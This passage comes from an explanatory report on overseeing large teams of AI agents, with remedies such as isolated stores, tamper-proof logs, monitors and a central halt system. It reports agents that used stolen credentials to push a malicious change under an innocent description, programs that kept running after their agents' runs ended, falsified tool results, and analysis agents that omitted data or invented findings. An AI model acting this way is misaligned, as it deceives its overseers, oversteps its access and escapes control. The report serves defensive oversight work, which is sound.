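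The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to other agents. These agents used about $400,000 of model credits (roughly $300 per transcript), which OpenAI provided for free. They wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

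One of the July agents had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and had given the change an innocent description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second agent that METR had review the case suggested that the first analysis agent might even have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found no clear case of an analysis agent lying, but couldn't rule it out, partly because the analysis agents ran on the same model that had taken part in the attack.

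METR still considers the delegation worthwhile, because it could not otherwise have done an investigation on this scale in the time available. A small team of agents would take far less work to investigate. Overseers of a large team should decide in advance what to record, because no one will be able to read everything afterwards.

### Remedies and what they cost

Giving each agent its own named store removes one accidental channel, and in Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment it ended all successful coordination. However, agents can then no longer reuse one another's work. If 1,000 agents each download the same 200-megabyte package, they transfer 200 gigabytes, whereas a shared cache would download it once. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, after the July incident, the company isolated its research workloads more strictly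 and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It reports great cost and delays to the company's research, and many workloads were still paused in mid-August.

When agents must share a store, each entry should identify its writer. Entries in Abrahamsson and colleagues' store didn't, so agents couldn't tell their own notes from others'. The store should add the name automatically, because agents that sign their own entries can impersonate one another. This adds almost no overhead, but overseers can't tell from a name why the agent wrote the entry.

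**Logs of the whole group.** *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends recording messages, with their times and routes; actions, such as bids and prices; and every read from or write to shared memory. Records of what agents read show which of them could have responded to a trace. The logs must also be stored where the agents can't alter them. METR found falsified tool results in about 7% of its transcripts, though all the ones it found were small and obvious tests.

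**Monitors.** OpenAI now runs detectors on its models' internal activity at every token and passes possible problems to automated investigators that use more computation. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computation it monitors. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. The July agents sent more than a thousand messages within a few hours of the first one, so a group can do a lot before anyone intervenes.

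Monitors can also flag honest groups by mistake. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) argues that a monitor must be tested on honest groups that resemble colluding ones. In some of the paper's test groups, agents coordinate honestly in private, and in others they are told to collude but refuse. Suppose one group in a thousand colludes, and a monitor catches 90% of those but flags 2% of honest groups. Among 100,000 groups, it raises 90 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only about one alarm in 23 is real.

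Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family, because copies of a model may fail in the same way. This is sensible, but the other model may be weaker, and its supplier may gain access to confidential work. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity needs access to the model itself, which a shop wouldn't have for its payment provider's agent.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt the output of any model workload on its research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision. Model output also stops if the system fails, so agents can't escape control by disabling the system, but an ordinary fault could interrupt all research. Making that decision is likely to take much longer than 35 seconds.

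Stopping the models doesn't necessarily stop programs they have already started. In July, some agents set up programs to send information to the message board after their own runs had ended. A halt can also come at a bad moment. If the shop's owner stops all four agents after they have switched off the old payment provider but before they have switched on the new one, customers can't pay. The owner should rehearse the halt at several points in the move, checking each time that the agents and their programs have stopped and that the shop can still take payments.
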